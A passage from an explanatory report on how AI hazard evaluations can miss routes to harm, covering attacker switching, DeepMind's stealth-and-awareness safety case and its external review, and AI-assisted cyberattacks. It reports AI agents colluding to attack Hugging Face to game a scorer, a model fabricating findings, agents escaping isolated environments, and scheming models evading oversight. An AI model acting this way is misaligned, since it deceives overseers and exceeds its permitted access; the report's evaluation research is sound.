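B works better for both groups. A looks easier in the bottom row only because elite attackers have mostly chosen A and ordinary ones have mostly chosen B. A defender who sees only that row would think A was about four times as likely to succeed, and would strengthen the defenses against it. If the new defenses push attackers from A to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. Records of past attacks reflect who chose which route, so they can be a poor guide to what the same people would achieve on a different one.

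### Hijackings after metal detectors

All these examples assume that attackers switch. The best-known attempt to test this concerns aircraft hijacking. In January 1973, the United States began screening all airline passengers for weapons. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), studied quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988. They predicted the count for each type of attack from recent counts of every type, and added variables that switched on when a policy began. This let them see whether a fall in one type of attack came with a rise in another.

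The study tested six policies. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking, such as kidnapping, increased. Similarly, after the US fortified its embassies, attacks on the buildings fell, but assassinations of officials outside them rose.

The timing makes the hijacking result hard to interpret. The United States and Cuba reached an agreement on the treatment of hijackers in February 1973, a month after screening began, and many hijackers of American planes had been heading for Cuba. A variable that switches on in early 1973 and stays on also picks up the effects of anything else that changed around then. Only about 20 quarters of data predate the detectors. Incident counts also don't show whether total harm fell, because a kidnapping and a hijacking can endanger very different numbers of people.

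A later study, *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (2005) by Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero, separated terrorists from other hijackers, such as people who wanted a ransom or a way to another country. The security measures it examined significantly reduced hijackings by the others but not by terrorists. If few terrorists gave up hijacking, the detectors can't have pushed many of them into kidnapping. But the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that there was no effect, and the two studies used different data and methods. Together they make it plausible that some terrorists switched, but how many did is very uncertain.

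Research on ordinary crime also points to partial switching. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting. It found displacement, in which crime moves elsewhere or changes form, in 26% of the observations. In 27%, crime also fell in places or forms that the measure didn't target. A determined terrorist group may well be more persistent than a car thief, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

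### Attackers who stay on one route

An attacker will switch only if the new route looks enough better to him to justify the trouble of switching. A burglar who has spent three months befriending a cleaner loses the benefit of that work if he moves to another building. He may also keep trying front doors out of habit.

Ideology can also keep an attacker from switching targets. A group may want to strike a particular building for what it represents, and may not be interested in another target with more victims. In its reply, DHS made the related point that terrorists' objectives are complex and hard to turn into a single quantity for a model to maximize.

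Attackers with poor information are harder to predict. A burglar can't switch to a window he has never noticed. He may also abandon a good route because he overestimates a new lock, or stay with a bad one because he hasn't heard about the lock. Brown and Cox suggest that defenders can use this by publishing credible information about their countermeasures to make attacks look less promising. They also describe how publication can go wrong. An attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five attacks may avoid the top two because they may be well defended and the bottom two because they may be too hard, and so choose the third.

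These frictions make fixed probabilities more accurate in the short run, but they are likely to weaken as attackers learn, recruit members or start new plans. They are also weaker for someone who hasn't yet committed to a route.

### When blocking a route lowers the total

Suppose an attacker's current route has an expected harm of H₁, and a new defense blocks it completely. With probability s he moves to another route, which has an expected harm of H₂. Otherwise he gives up. The defense then changes the total risk by:

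reduction = H₁ − s × H₂

If the burglar was going to take $1,000 from office 1, and there is a 50% chance that he moves to office 2 and takes $600 instead, then blocking office 1 saves $700 on average. If he is certain to move, blocking it saves $400. If he is certain to move and would take $990 from office 2, blocking office 1 saves only $10.

Blocking a route can't raise the expected harm from an attacker who knows all his options and wants to do as much harm as possible, since he was already on the most harmful route. It can raise the harm if he has a different aim or has misjudged his options. If the burglar chose office 2 because it was close to his car, a perfect lock there might send him to office 1, raising the expected loss from $600 to $1,000. In the records that Brown and Cox invented, elite attackers had mistakenly chosen A, and the new defenses moved them to a better option.

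Blocking a route therefore reduces harm most when the next route is much less harmful, or when switching to it is slow, expensive or likely to get the attacker caught. When several routes are almost equally good for the attacker and switching is easy, blocking one mostly shifts the risk to the others. Switching doesn't help the attacker avoid a defense at a step that every route shares.

### Reading AI indicators together

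Like a new lock, an AI system can change which route an attacker chooses by changing how hard each step is. The burglar with two routes into one building would choose the window, where his chance of success is 0.27, over the front door, where it is 0.036. If an AI system coaches him until his chance of picking the lock rises from 0.05 to 0.5, his chance of success through the front door rises to 0.36, so he switches to it. Evaluators who had listed only the front door would report that the system made the theft ten times as likely, when it actually raised his chance by a third, from 0.27 to 0.36.

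For an attacker who makes one attempt by his best route, the system's uplift on the whole harm is:

uplift = (best route with AI) − (best route without AI)

The best route may differ from case to case. Evaluators can't identify it from scores on single steps until they apply those scores to every route and compare the results.

The value of a safeguard also depends on the other routes. If the developer stops the system from helping with locks, the burglar goes back to the window and his chance of success returns to 0.27, so the safeguard removes all of the uplift. But suppose the system could also coach him at climbing, and raised his chance at that step from 0.3 to 0.6. His chance by the window route would then be 0.54, and he would choose it even if the system could help with locks. The safeguard on locks would therefore change nothing, and a low score on the lock-picking indicator would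 be just as irrelevant.

A new result for one step can change which other steps matter. When a developer adds a safeguard or gives a model a new tool, evaluators need to recalculate all the routes, including those whose steps haven't changed. They may also need to test steps they had skipped because no sensible attacker would have chosen the routes containing them before.

This is a particular problem when evaluators derive decompositions from past attacks. Google DeepMind's cyber framework, for example, relies on records of earlier incidents and the cost of attacks without AI tools. Those records show what attackers preferred when they had different tools and faced different defenses. An attack type that was rare because one phase was too expensive could become common if AI made that phase cheap.

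Recalculation can cover only the routes on the list. Developers safeguard the routes they know about, so attackers who switch are increasingly likely to use unlisted ones. An allowance for missing routes that was generous before the safeguards were added may be too small afterward.

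## When a step assumed necessary can be skipped

An attacker can sometimes skip the step that evaluators expected to stop him and keep the rest of his plan nearly the same, instead of switching to a different weapon or target.

A step is necessary only if every workable route to the harm includes it, so if even one workable route skips the step, evidence about that step alone can't rule out the harm.

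### How a step turns out to be optional

Suppose evaluators decide that a burglar stealing a projector must pick the front lock without leaving a scratch. He can kick the door in instead, because the projector will be gone by the time the staff see the damage in the morning. The evaluators required a neater result than the theft needed.

A contractor whose key card opens a building can burgle it without picking the lock. Similarly, an AI system can start with access because an engineer gave it broad permissions, even though evaluators may have expected the system to have to gain that access itself.

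The harm can also happen without anyone intending it. Movers with the wrong room number might take the projector to the dump. They wouldn't choose a quiet hour or hide from a guard, because they wouldn't expect anyone to stop them. Their error shows that a company can lose its projector without anyone picking a lock. But it isn't theft, so if the evaluators' list covers only the steps needed for theft, the movers don't show that the list is wrong.

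### Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The Google DeepMind safety case mentioned earlier comes from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), by Mary Phuong and colleagues. It covers Gemini 2.5 Pro and concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that conflict with its developers' intentions. The model works inside the company, where it might sabotage code, research or people's decisions.

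The argument relies on two capabilities. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model operates. The argument runs as follows:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.
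3. So Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. A developer who can make this argument doesn't have to show that the model has good aims, which is much harder. But the tests support only the second premise, because even a very low stealth score is not evidence that severe harm requires stealth.

Phuong and colleagues defended the need for stealth by comparing the model with human employees. They argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people. Their diagram of the argument contains a stronger claim: "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm."

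The paper's abstract describes the models as "almost certainly incapable" of such harm. This argument can justify near certainty only if each premise is at least as certain as the conclusion. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the first premise is false and a 5% chance that the second is. The conclusion is then guaranteed only to be at least 85% likely. Better tests could reduce the 5%, but not the 10%.

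### What the tests found

The paper introduced five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google describes one of each in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. In the stealth test, the model works in customer support and has to resolve as many requests as possible. It can work faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalizes them. In the situational awareness test, a setting severely limits how much the model can write at a time. The model gets a task that requires a longer answer, and can complete it only by noticing the limit and changing the setting.

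Given 50 attempts at each, Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of the four stealth tests that Google counted. Google described the model's performance as broadly similar to that of the Gemini 2.5 models.

In one test, the earlier models steered people toward bad decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The reviewers thought this test measured persuasion more than stealth. They also noted that nine of the eleven awareness tests depend on the same insight, that the model must change a configuration file, and counted only about three distinct tests. They judged the results moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on these tasks, and weak evidence that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use.

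Google later used the same reasoning for Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers had found that the model had a substantial tendency toward strategic deception in certain limited circumstances, but Google considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. Google called this approach exploratory and tied no explicit criteria for accepting risk to the tests. Even so, it used the claim that harm requires both capabilities to help interpret a worrying result.

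### A search for routes that need neither capability

The external review appeared in April 2026. Stephen Barrett led a team of six, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They aimed to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the safety case.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle too early on one view. The team then checked the scope and logic of the argument. Two members took separate branches and criticized each other's work. Phuong and colleagues had not published a model of the whole deployed system, so the team drew up its own, with eleven components, including tools, memory, monitors and human approval. According to the reviewers, the tests covered only the language model at the center of the system.

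The reviewers also brainstormed their own routes to severe harm and developed four kinds of route in detail. They found that mistakes by employees gave the clearest examples of harm without either capability. In one scenario, an engineer lets a coding agent work on systems close to those that serve customers. The agent changes some settings, the automated checks pass, and a colleague approves the change without seeing that it makes an outage more likely. Ordinary variation in traffic then sets off a cascade of failures in Google's cloud service, which affects payment processors, airlines and hospitals. The agent only needs to be able to write and modify code.

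In another scenario, a security tool writes a patch that contains a new flaw, and outsiders exploit it. In a third, less convincing scenario, an agent in a badly isolated test environment explores what it can reach, takes credentials and establishes itself outside the company. The reviewers classify situational awareness as helpful but not necessary here, even though the agent finds and uses details of its surroundings, which is very close to what Google means by the term.

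They rated all three scenarios moderately plausible if the company adds no further defenses. They did not estimate how often any of them would happen or how much it would cost.

The coding agent has no hidden aim, so it is not a counter-example to a claim about scheming. The reviewers describe another route that challenges that claim more directly. They argue that a misaligned model could gradually weaken a company's safety systems without much stealth, because people could not reliably check the volume of code it produced. The model would probably still need situational awareness. The reviewers rated this route low to moderate in plausibility and supported it with reasoning rather than a recorded case.

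The reviewers add that a model's instructions, stored notes and tools may contain information that it had to discover in the tests. An employee might also give it sensitive documents. The model would then skip the step at which the evaluators expected it to fail.

To repair the logic, the reviewers recommended that the developer show that the model lacks both capabilities instead of at least one. Here is how much that would help if different routes needed different capabilities:

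| What the route requires | Model lacks only stealth | Model lacks only awareness | Model lacks both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth and awareness | Out of reach | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| Stealth alone | Out of reach | Open | Out of reach |
| Awareness alone | Open | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| Neither | Open | Open | Open |

The stronger requirement would address the two middle rows. The coding agent's outage belongs in the bottom row, where scores on stealth and awareness make no difference.

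### What the cited sources support

Phuong and colleagues said experts agree that situational awareness is necessary, and cited two sources. The first, a 2022 essay by Ajeya Cotra, supports the idea that a model needs some awareness to scheme deliberately, but doesn't establish how much. The second, a 2024 paper by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, treats awareness as important for deception, but also discusses failures that require none, such as a model learning the wrong goal in training.

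The claim about human oversight had less support. The diagram labels that support "threat modelling and examples," but the reviewers found no formal threat modeling or worked examples, only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. The comparison works only if ordinary oversight has a good record of preventing severe harm by insiders, companies watch AI systems at least as closely as they watch staff, and AI systems resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight. The reviewers concluded in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that the paper had established none of these conditions.

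A claim with weak support may still be true, so the reviewers also looked for cases that would refute it.

### Two accidents and a rogue trader

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, someone had access to a sensitive system and the ordinary checks failed. The reviewers argued that neither event required skilled covert behavior.

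Phuong and colleagues had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it themselves as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million, so the case doesn't meet that definition, but it does show how quickly a bad change can do damage.

CrowdStrike's outage very probably counts. The reviewers put the cost at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. They cite a news article whose headline gives £2.3 billion as a maximum, not a minimum, but losses in other countries add to the total.

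Both events were accidents, whereas the argument is mainly about a model that causes harm on purpose and hides what it is doing. The claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm is false if taken literally, because people at CrowdStrike caused it by accident, but if the claim covers only sabotage, an accident can't refute it directly.

An accident can be evidence about sabotage. If an employee had sent out the same CrowdStrike file on purpose, checks that examined only the file would have let it through, and the same computers would have crashed. The employee would not have needed to stay hidden afterward. But he would have had to know in advance which faulty file would pass, whereas CrowdStrike produced one by accident. The outage therefore shows that one accepted change can cause severe harm, but not that a saboteur could produce such a change at will.

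The lesson also applies better to fast harms than to slow ones. A saboteur who can do all the damage in 45 minutes may not care whether anyone catches him the next day, but one who wants to distort a research program for a year has to avoid discovery for most of that time. Neither accident is much help in estimating how much stealth he would need.

In an appendix, the reviewers briefly mention a third case. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion closing positions that a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up without authorization. The loss was easily large enough to count as severe harm and the deception was deliberate, but Kerviel hid his positions with fictitious trades, so the case is not an example of severe harm without stealth. At most, it suggests that a person can cause severe harm with less than top human-level stealth. Even that depends on how skilled his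 concealment was, and Phuong and colleagues had already made an exception for the most skilled people.

### What remains of the argument

The three cases don't refute the hypothesis that scheming requires both capabilities, because none of them combines severe harm, a deliberate plan and an absence of stealth. But the threshold of top human-level stealth looks too high for a model that can do all its damage through one approved change. It is more plausible for sabotage that takes months.

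The broader conclusion, given in the diagram as the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned," is harder to defend because it doesn't mention scheming. This could be loose wording, but the reviewers understood that Google DeepMind left scheming out on purpose because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, accidents are a fair test of that assumption, and the failure of ordinary checks at CrowdStrike is evidence against it.

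Google DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. Phuong and colleagues had acknowledged several of the weaknesses in their original paper. They noted that a model might act too fast for people to intervene, have more opportunities than a person to cause harm, or write code too advanced for people to understand. They also noted that people might oversee AI systems less closely than employees, partly because close oversight is expensive. Each of these would reduce the stealth a model needs.

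They also had doubts about the tests. The tasks might be too hard or too specific, the human comparison groups were small, and a model might do badly because testers failed to draw out its full ability or because it underperformed on purpose. They still expected the safety case to hold for the immediate successors of the models they tested, within about four months. The reviewers objected that the paper neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They judged the paper by the standard for a decision to deploy a model, although they could not tell whether Google had used the paper for such a decision or meant it only as research.

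Google described the argument more narrowly in its November 2025 report, before the review appeared. It said a model needs the two capabilities to cause severe harm through code, research or decision sabotage, the three threats Google expects to be important. This version is easier to defend because outages caused by mistakes no longer contradict it. But a model's failure on the tests then rules out only those three kinds of sabotage.

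Google added a Stealth and Situational Awareness level to its framework in April 2026 and describes it as a baseline above which misalignment risks may begin to arise. This again assumes that the risks are small below the baseline. The level requires enough stealth to get around "basic oversight mechanisms," which seems less demanding than top human-level stealth.

For a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, the tests no longer show a clear failure that could support an argument. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's safety report, in which the company says it cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching this level. Google has therefore had to rely more on other protections, including a system that monitors its AI agents. Those protections might also catch some accidents, which a test of stealth cannot do.

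### One credible case without the step

Evaluators can apply the reviewers' approach to any step on a list by looking for one credible case of the harm without it. A conclusive case meets three conditions:

- The harm is at least as severe as the one in the threat model.
- The actor and the circumstances fall within the scope of the claim.
- The step is truly absent, and not merely easy or already complete when the evaluators start watching.

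Knight Capital's loss fails the first condition, CrowdStrike's outage fails the second if the claim is only about deliberate action, and Kerviel's trading fails the third. These near misses are still useful because each shows a part of the claim that needs a better defense.

Google DeepMind's cyber framework would be a good place to try this. Weaponization was the most common bottleneck, but it met the cost threshold in only nine of the thirteen historical attacks. In the other four, the attackers may have skipped weaponization, or they may have completed it at a cost below the threshold. An evaluator could start with those four and check whether the attackers reused existing tools or needed no malicious code at all.

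The case can be hypothetical. Few of the harms that worry AI developers have happened, so evaluators will often have to construct scenarios like the one with the coding agent. A constructed scenario is weaker evidence than a real event because its author may have overlooked an obstacle that would prevent it. Developers can ask people who run the relevant systems whether each part could happen, and can sometimes test it safely.

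Evaluators who find a good counter-example to the claim that a step is necessary can lower the threshold for that step, add the new route to the list of routes, or narrow the claim. If they find none, the claim gains some support, but how much depends on how hard they looked and whether they had a reason to want it to be true.

Narrowing a claim is often reasonable. A safety case about scheming doesn't have to cover honest mistakes, but someone still has to assess the harms it leaves out. The reviewers noted that Google DeepMind had elsewhere identified mistakes as a category of risk, but that its safety framework at the time did not cover them.

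## When AI help is combined with outside people, tools and services

Evaluators who build an indicator must decide what the test subject may use. In Google DeepMind's cyber framework, the model worked alone. In the largest public laboratory trial of AI help for beginners, participants could read online forums but not post questions. Such limits make results easier to compare, but a criminal can ignore them and hire a specialist, rent a service, download ordinary software or consult several AI systems.

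Criminals already combine AI with other resources. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers who resell access to the networks they break into and free software that automates much of an attack. One group stole a company's access to an AI service and used it against other organizations for about three weeks. Evaluators who give a test subject a small AI budget assume a limit that this group didn't face.

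AI systems can also complement one another. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt found in 2024 that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is judged safe on its own.

### Three steps at 0.1 each

Suppose a burglar wants to steal a crated machine from a warehouse. He must open the lock, silence the alarm and drive a forklift, and he has an independent 0.1 chance of managing each. His chance of getting the machine is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If an AI system coaches him on locks and raises his chance of opening the lock to 0.9, his overall chance rises to 0.009.

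Now suppose he has two friends, one who used to install alarms and one who drives forklifts for a living, and they raise the other two steps to 0.9. The same coaching has a very different effect:

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar alone | 0.001 | 0.009 | 9 | 0.008 |
| Burglar with both friends | 0.081 | 0.729 | 9 | 0.648 |

AI multiplies his chance by nine in both rows, but the absolute gain is 81 times larger when he has friends. Expected harm depends on the absolute gain, so a report of "ninefold uplift" means little unless it also gives the chance without AI.

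Evaluators can easily overlook the gain in the top row. If 100 such burglars tried alone with AI and 100 tried alone without it, there is a 37% chance that nobody in either group would succeed. With friends, the expected number of successes would be about 73 in the group with AI and about 8 in the group without it.

It is also unclear how much of the danger to attribute to the AI system. AI and the friends together raise the burglar's chance by 0.728. The AI system alone adds 0.008 and the friends alone add 0.080, so the remaining 0.640 arises only when he has both. A developer could truthfully cite the 0.008 that its system adds for a burglar without friends, while a critic could just as truthfully cite the 0.648 it adds for one who has them.

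AI can also change which resources an actor seeks. The friends raise the burglar's chance of success by 0.08 without AI coaching and by 0.72 with it. If the machine is worth $10,000 to him and he ignores the risk of prison, he should be willing to pay them up to $800 without the coaching and $7,200 with it. An actor profile that was accurate before a model's release may therefore understate the actor's resources afterward, because the model has made outside help more valuable.

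Outside help can also make AI redundant. If the burglar hires a locksmith who can open nine locks in ten, AI coaching on locks adds almost nothing. Evaluators may therefore overstate uplift if they bar the comparison group from using a resource that real actors have and that does the same job as the model. They understate it if the resource does a different job that the actor also needs.

Nuclear weapons are an extreme example. CSIS points out that a model may explain how to enrich uranium, but it can't supply centrifuges or fissile material, so an ordinary person would still be far from able to build a bomb. CSIS also cites a 2025 argument by David Allison and Stephen Herzog that AI may lower the knowledge barriers for states that already have scientists, industry or civilian reactors. A state that has already mastered every step would gain little. The absolute gain tends to be largest for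 an actor who lacks only what the model provides.

### Beginners or people with one gap

Many tests of biological risk recruit beginners. Some critics argue that these are the wrong people to test, because someone with partial expertise and one gap has more to gain from AI help.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people in a 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the risk researcher David Manheim says that the cult could make the chemical but had not worked out how to use it effectively. Most evaluations concentrate on designing and producing a pathogen, and Jasper Götting of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio says that the operational side is less well understood. A test of how beginners perform in a laboratory with a model's help could miss a group like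 Aum Shinrikyo.

The critics also argue that people with training are likely to benefit from a new model before beginners do, because they know what to ask and can spot the model's mistakes. If developers wait for beginners to succeed, the warning may come years late.

The main reply is that there are far more beginners than experts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people who would kill on a large scale if it became easy. As a rough illustration, suppose one person in a million would try. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates.

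Whether numbers outweigh skill depends on how many steps the route has. Suppose AI raises one step from 0.1 to 0.9 for everybody, and each malicious person makes one attempt. Beginners have a 0.1 chance at every other step and experts have 0.9. Add an invented middle group of 3 million people with some training, who have a 0.5 chance at every other step and include three malicious people. AI then causes this many extra successes:

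| Steps on the route | 300 beginners | 3 people with some training | 0.2 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.0024 | 0.075 | 0.094 |

Beginners account for most of the extra risk on a three-step route, the middle group contributes the largest share at four and five steps, and experts do at six. So someone who thinks making a biological weapon involves many separate difficulties should worry more about trained people, unless AI helps beginners with most of those difficulties at once.

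The calculation assumes that trained people are as likely as anyone else to want to do harm. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet Transformer notes that biological attacks remain extremely rare. The deadliest in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. But a senior biodefense researcher probably sent those letters, so experts do sometimes want to do harm. The table also omits the possibility that a successful expert might do much more damage than a successful beginner.

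The two sides may be answering different questions. Tests on trained people are better for early warning, but estimating total risk also requires results for beginners, weighted by how many people in each group might try.

In cyberattacks, the distinction between beginner and expert is already unclear. Anthropic reports that a lone activist and several profit-seeking criminals used AI to sustain campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. According to CyberScoop, one operation Anthropic disrupted was a workshop run by Chinese undergraduates that produced software exploits. The students seem more like people with partial expertise than complete beginners. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how often such people succeed.

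*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) offers similar evidence from a larger sample. It gave a risk score to each of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year. Account holders' technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, which is a reason not to build an actor profile around skill alone. But the correlation doesn't show who gains most from AI, because the score measures how concerning an account's activity was, not how much more likely AI made an attack.

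### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its Claude model to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, and investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

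The AI system did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from studying a system to attacking it, and decided which data to take. The group mostly used ordinary open-source security tools. Its own software mainly connected those tools to the model and carried results from one task to the next.

Evaluators could have scored each of these tasks accurately and still underestimated the campaign. Guru and colleagues later found that the group had used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of cyberattacks. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had each used about as many, and several low-risk accounts had used more. Yet the group received the maximum risk score of 100, which Guru and colleagues attribute to how it linked the techniques together. The comparison is a little circular, since the score also counts observed impact and the group had broken into government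 systems. Still, it shows that a list of techniques was not enough to identify the most dangerous user.

A test of the model alone would also have left out the people who checked its work. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting stolen passwords that didn't work. An evaluator would reasonably score that as a failure, but the group could have someone check the results. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the model worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. A few minutes of human review can therefore make a run succeed in practice even if the model would have failed the same task in a test.

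Safety tests that examine requests one by one could also have missed the campaign because each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so it can't rule out that the group also used other AI systems.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation. The day after the theft, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported that there was no evidence of AI in the attack. In its own account, published on November 3, Binance described a role for AI that few hazard tests consider.

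According to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack*, the operation began in June, when an employee on Binance's digital wallet development team downloaded a tool the hackers had tampered with. In September, another engineer went through a sham job interview and downloaded malicious code. On October 20, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' computers. They carried out the theft nine days later.

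ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* quotes Binance as saying that the attackers "combined a range of techniques." In UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*, the security executive Ori Segal says that the new part was their use of the victim's AI tool, and that they could have managed the rest without a language model.

Indicator batteries usually measure what a model can do for an attacker who has chosen to use it. Here the AI system belonged to the victim, and what mattered was probably the access Binance had given it. A developer could thoroughly test a model's ability to write malware or find software flaws and learn nothing about this danger. To find it, evaluators would have to list AI tools inside the target among the resources an attacker might capture, and test what someone could do with a captured one.

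Scoring steps separately also misses that a failed attempt can give an attacker information that makes a later step easier. Binance detected the June intrusion, replaced the computer and changed the employee's credentials, so a tester might have recorded a failed attack. But the hackers had already learned who worked on the wallet team.

The theft is poor evidence of how much AI increases risk. Public accounts don't establish how capable the internal tool was, or whether the hackers could have reached the two developers' computers without it. The hackers might well have found another way in, since they had months to prepare and Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026.

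### The Hugging Face break-in

Outside help can also come from other copies of the same AI system. In July 2026, OpenAI gave a set of cybersecurity problems to tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that can take actions on a computer by themselves. OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation, but some of the problems were accidentally impossible, and agents that received them began looking for ways to cheat.

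METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the automatic scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers.

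The agents divided up the work. One sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others passed on parts of their assignments. Some ran experiments that risked their own scores to get information for the rest. METR concluded that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone.

A test of one isolated agent can't measure this, and neither can a calculation that treats many agents as many separate attempts. Suppose a task has three steps and an agent has a 0.1 chance at each. Ten agents that never communicate have about a 1% chance that at least one completes all three. If they can share finished steps, each step needs only one agent to solve it, and the chance rises to:

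(1 − 0.9¹⁰)³ ≈ 0.28

Sharing makes success about 28 times as likely, even though no agent is more capable. The real advantage is probably smaller, because copies of one model tend to get stuck on the same problems. But agents can also share ideas and warnings before any of them has finished a step.

The break-in also shows that listing the allowed resources isn't enough. OpenAI's experiment permitted no contact between agents, but a shared software service made contact possible. Undetected help can also make an agent look more capable than it is, if it passes a test using another agent's clues. Evaluators need to check test records for resources that the subject was not supposed to have.

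METR's account is incomplete. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 very long transcripts, which they analyzed largely with AI agents that were often unreliable. They also say a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from their data.

### Stating the resources and varying them

The simplest improvement is for evaluators to publish a list of the people, money, equipment, software, other AI systems, existing access and time available to the test subject, and to say which of these the comparison group had. CSIS recommends that an evaluation also identify the actor, the barrier that the model weakens, and the human work and physical constraints that remain. With that list, a reader can see that a result applies to, say, a beginner with a search engine and no laboratory contacts, and ask how it might change for someone with a contact.

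Evaluators can then vary the resources. To test one resource, they need four groups, matching the four probabilities in the warehouse table: one with neither the model nor the resource, one with only the model, one with only the resource, and one with both. If adding the model improves results much more with the resource than without it, the two are complements, and the threat model should include actors who have both. If adding the model improves results less with the resource than without it, the resource can replace the model.

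Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Five resources, each present or absent, make 32 combinations, and testing each with and without the model takes 64 groups. A smaller design compares subjects who have all five resources with subjects who lack just one, which takes 12 groups. This can mislead when two resources do the same job, because removing either one alone changes nothing and both look unimportant.

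Evaluators can also complete a step themselves instead of supplying the resource needed for it. To test the burglar's coaching, they could switch off the alarm, provide a forklift driver and watch him try only the lock. The test would show the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 with far fewer participants than a trial of the whole burglary. They would then multiply the lock result by the chances that different actors have at the other two steps. This works only if the steps are separate, and the evaluators may provide a neater result than an actual accomplice would.

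Specialized AI tools should be assessed in combination with chatbots because people increasingly use them together. A Transformer reporter with a doctorate in neuroscience searched a database of AI-predicted protein structures and understood little of the results. A chatbot could define the terms, but she judged that turning its answers into anything useful would still take exhausting effort. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects AI agents to soon run such tools and explain the results in plain language. Testing the chatbot and the biology tool separately would then miss what a person could do with an agent that connects them.

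Tests on trained people are harder to organize than tests on beginners because two experts can differ enormously in experience. Evaluators can get around this by having each expert complete one task with the model and another of similar difficulty without it, then comparing the two results. Experts can use every other resource they normally would in both tasks. Half start with the model and half without, so that practice doesn't favor either condition. The tasks must be different enough that finishing one doesn't give away the other. Experts who start with the model may also learn a technique from it and use it in the second task, which would make the model look less helpful than it was.

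## How evaluators can search for routes they have left out

A list of routes that looks complete makes it harder to think of what is missing. Reading the list is therefore a poor way to start checking it for gaps, though it is how people usually start.

### A car that will not start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems." Some people saw a version with three of the six main branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch they could see.

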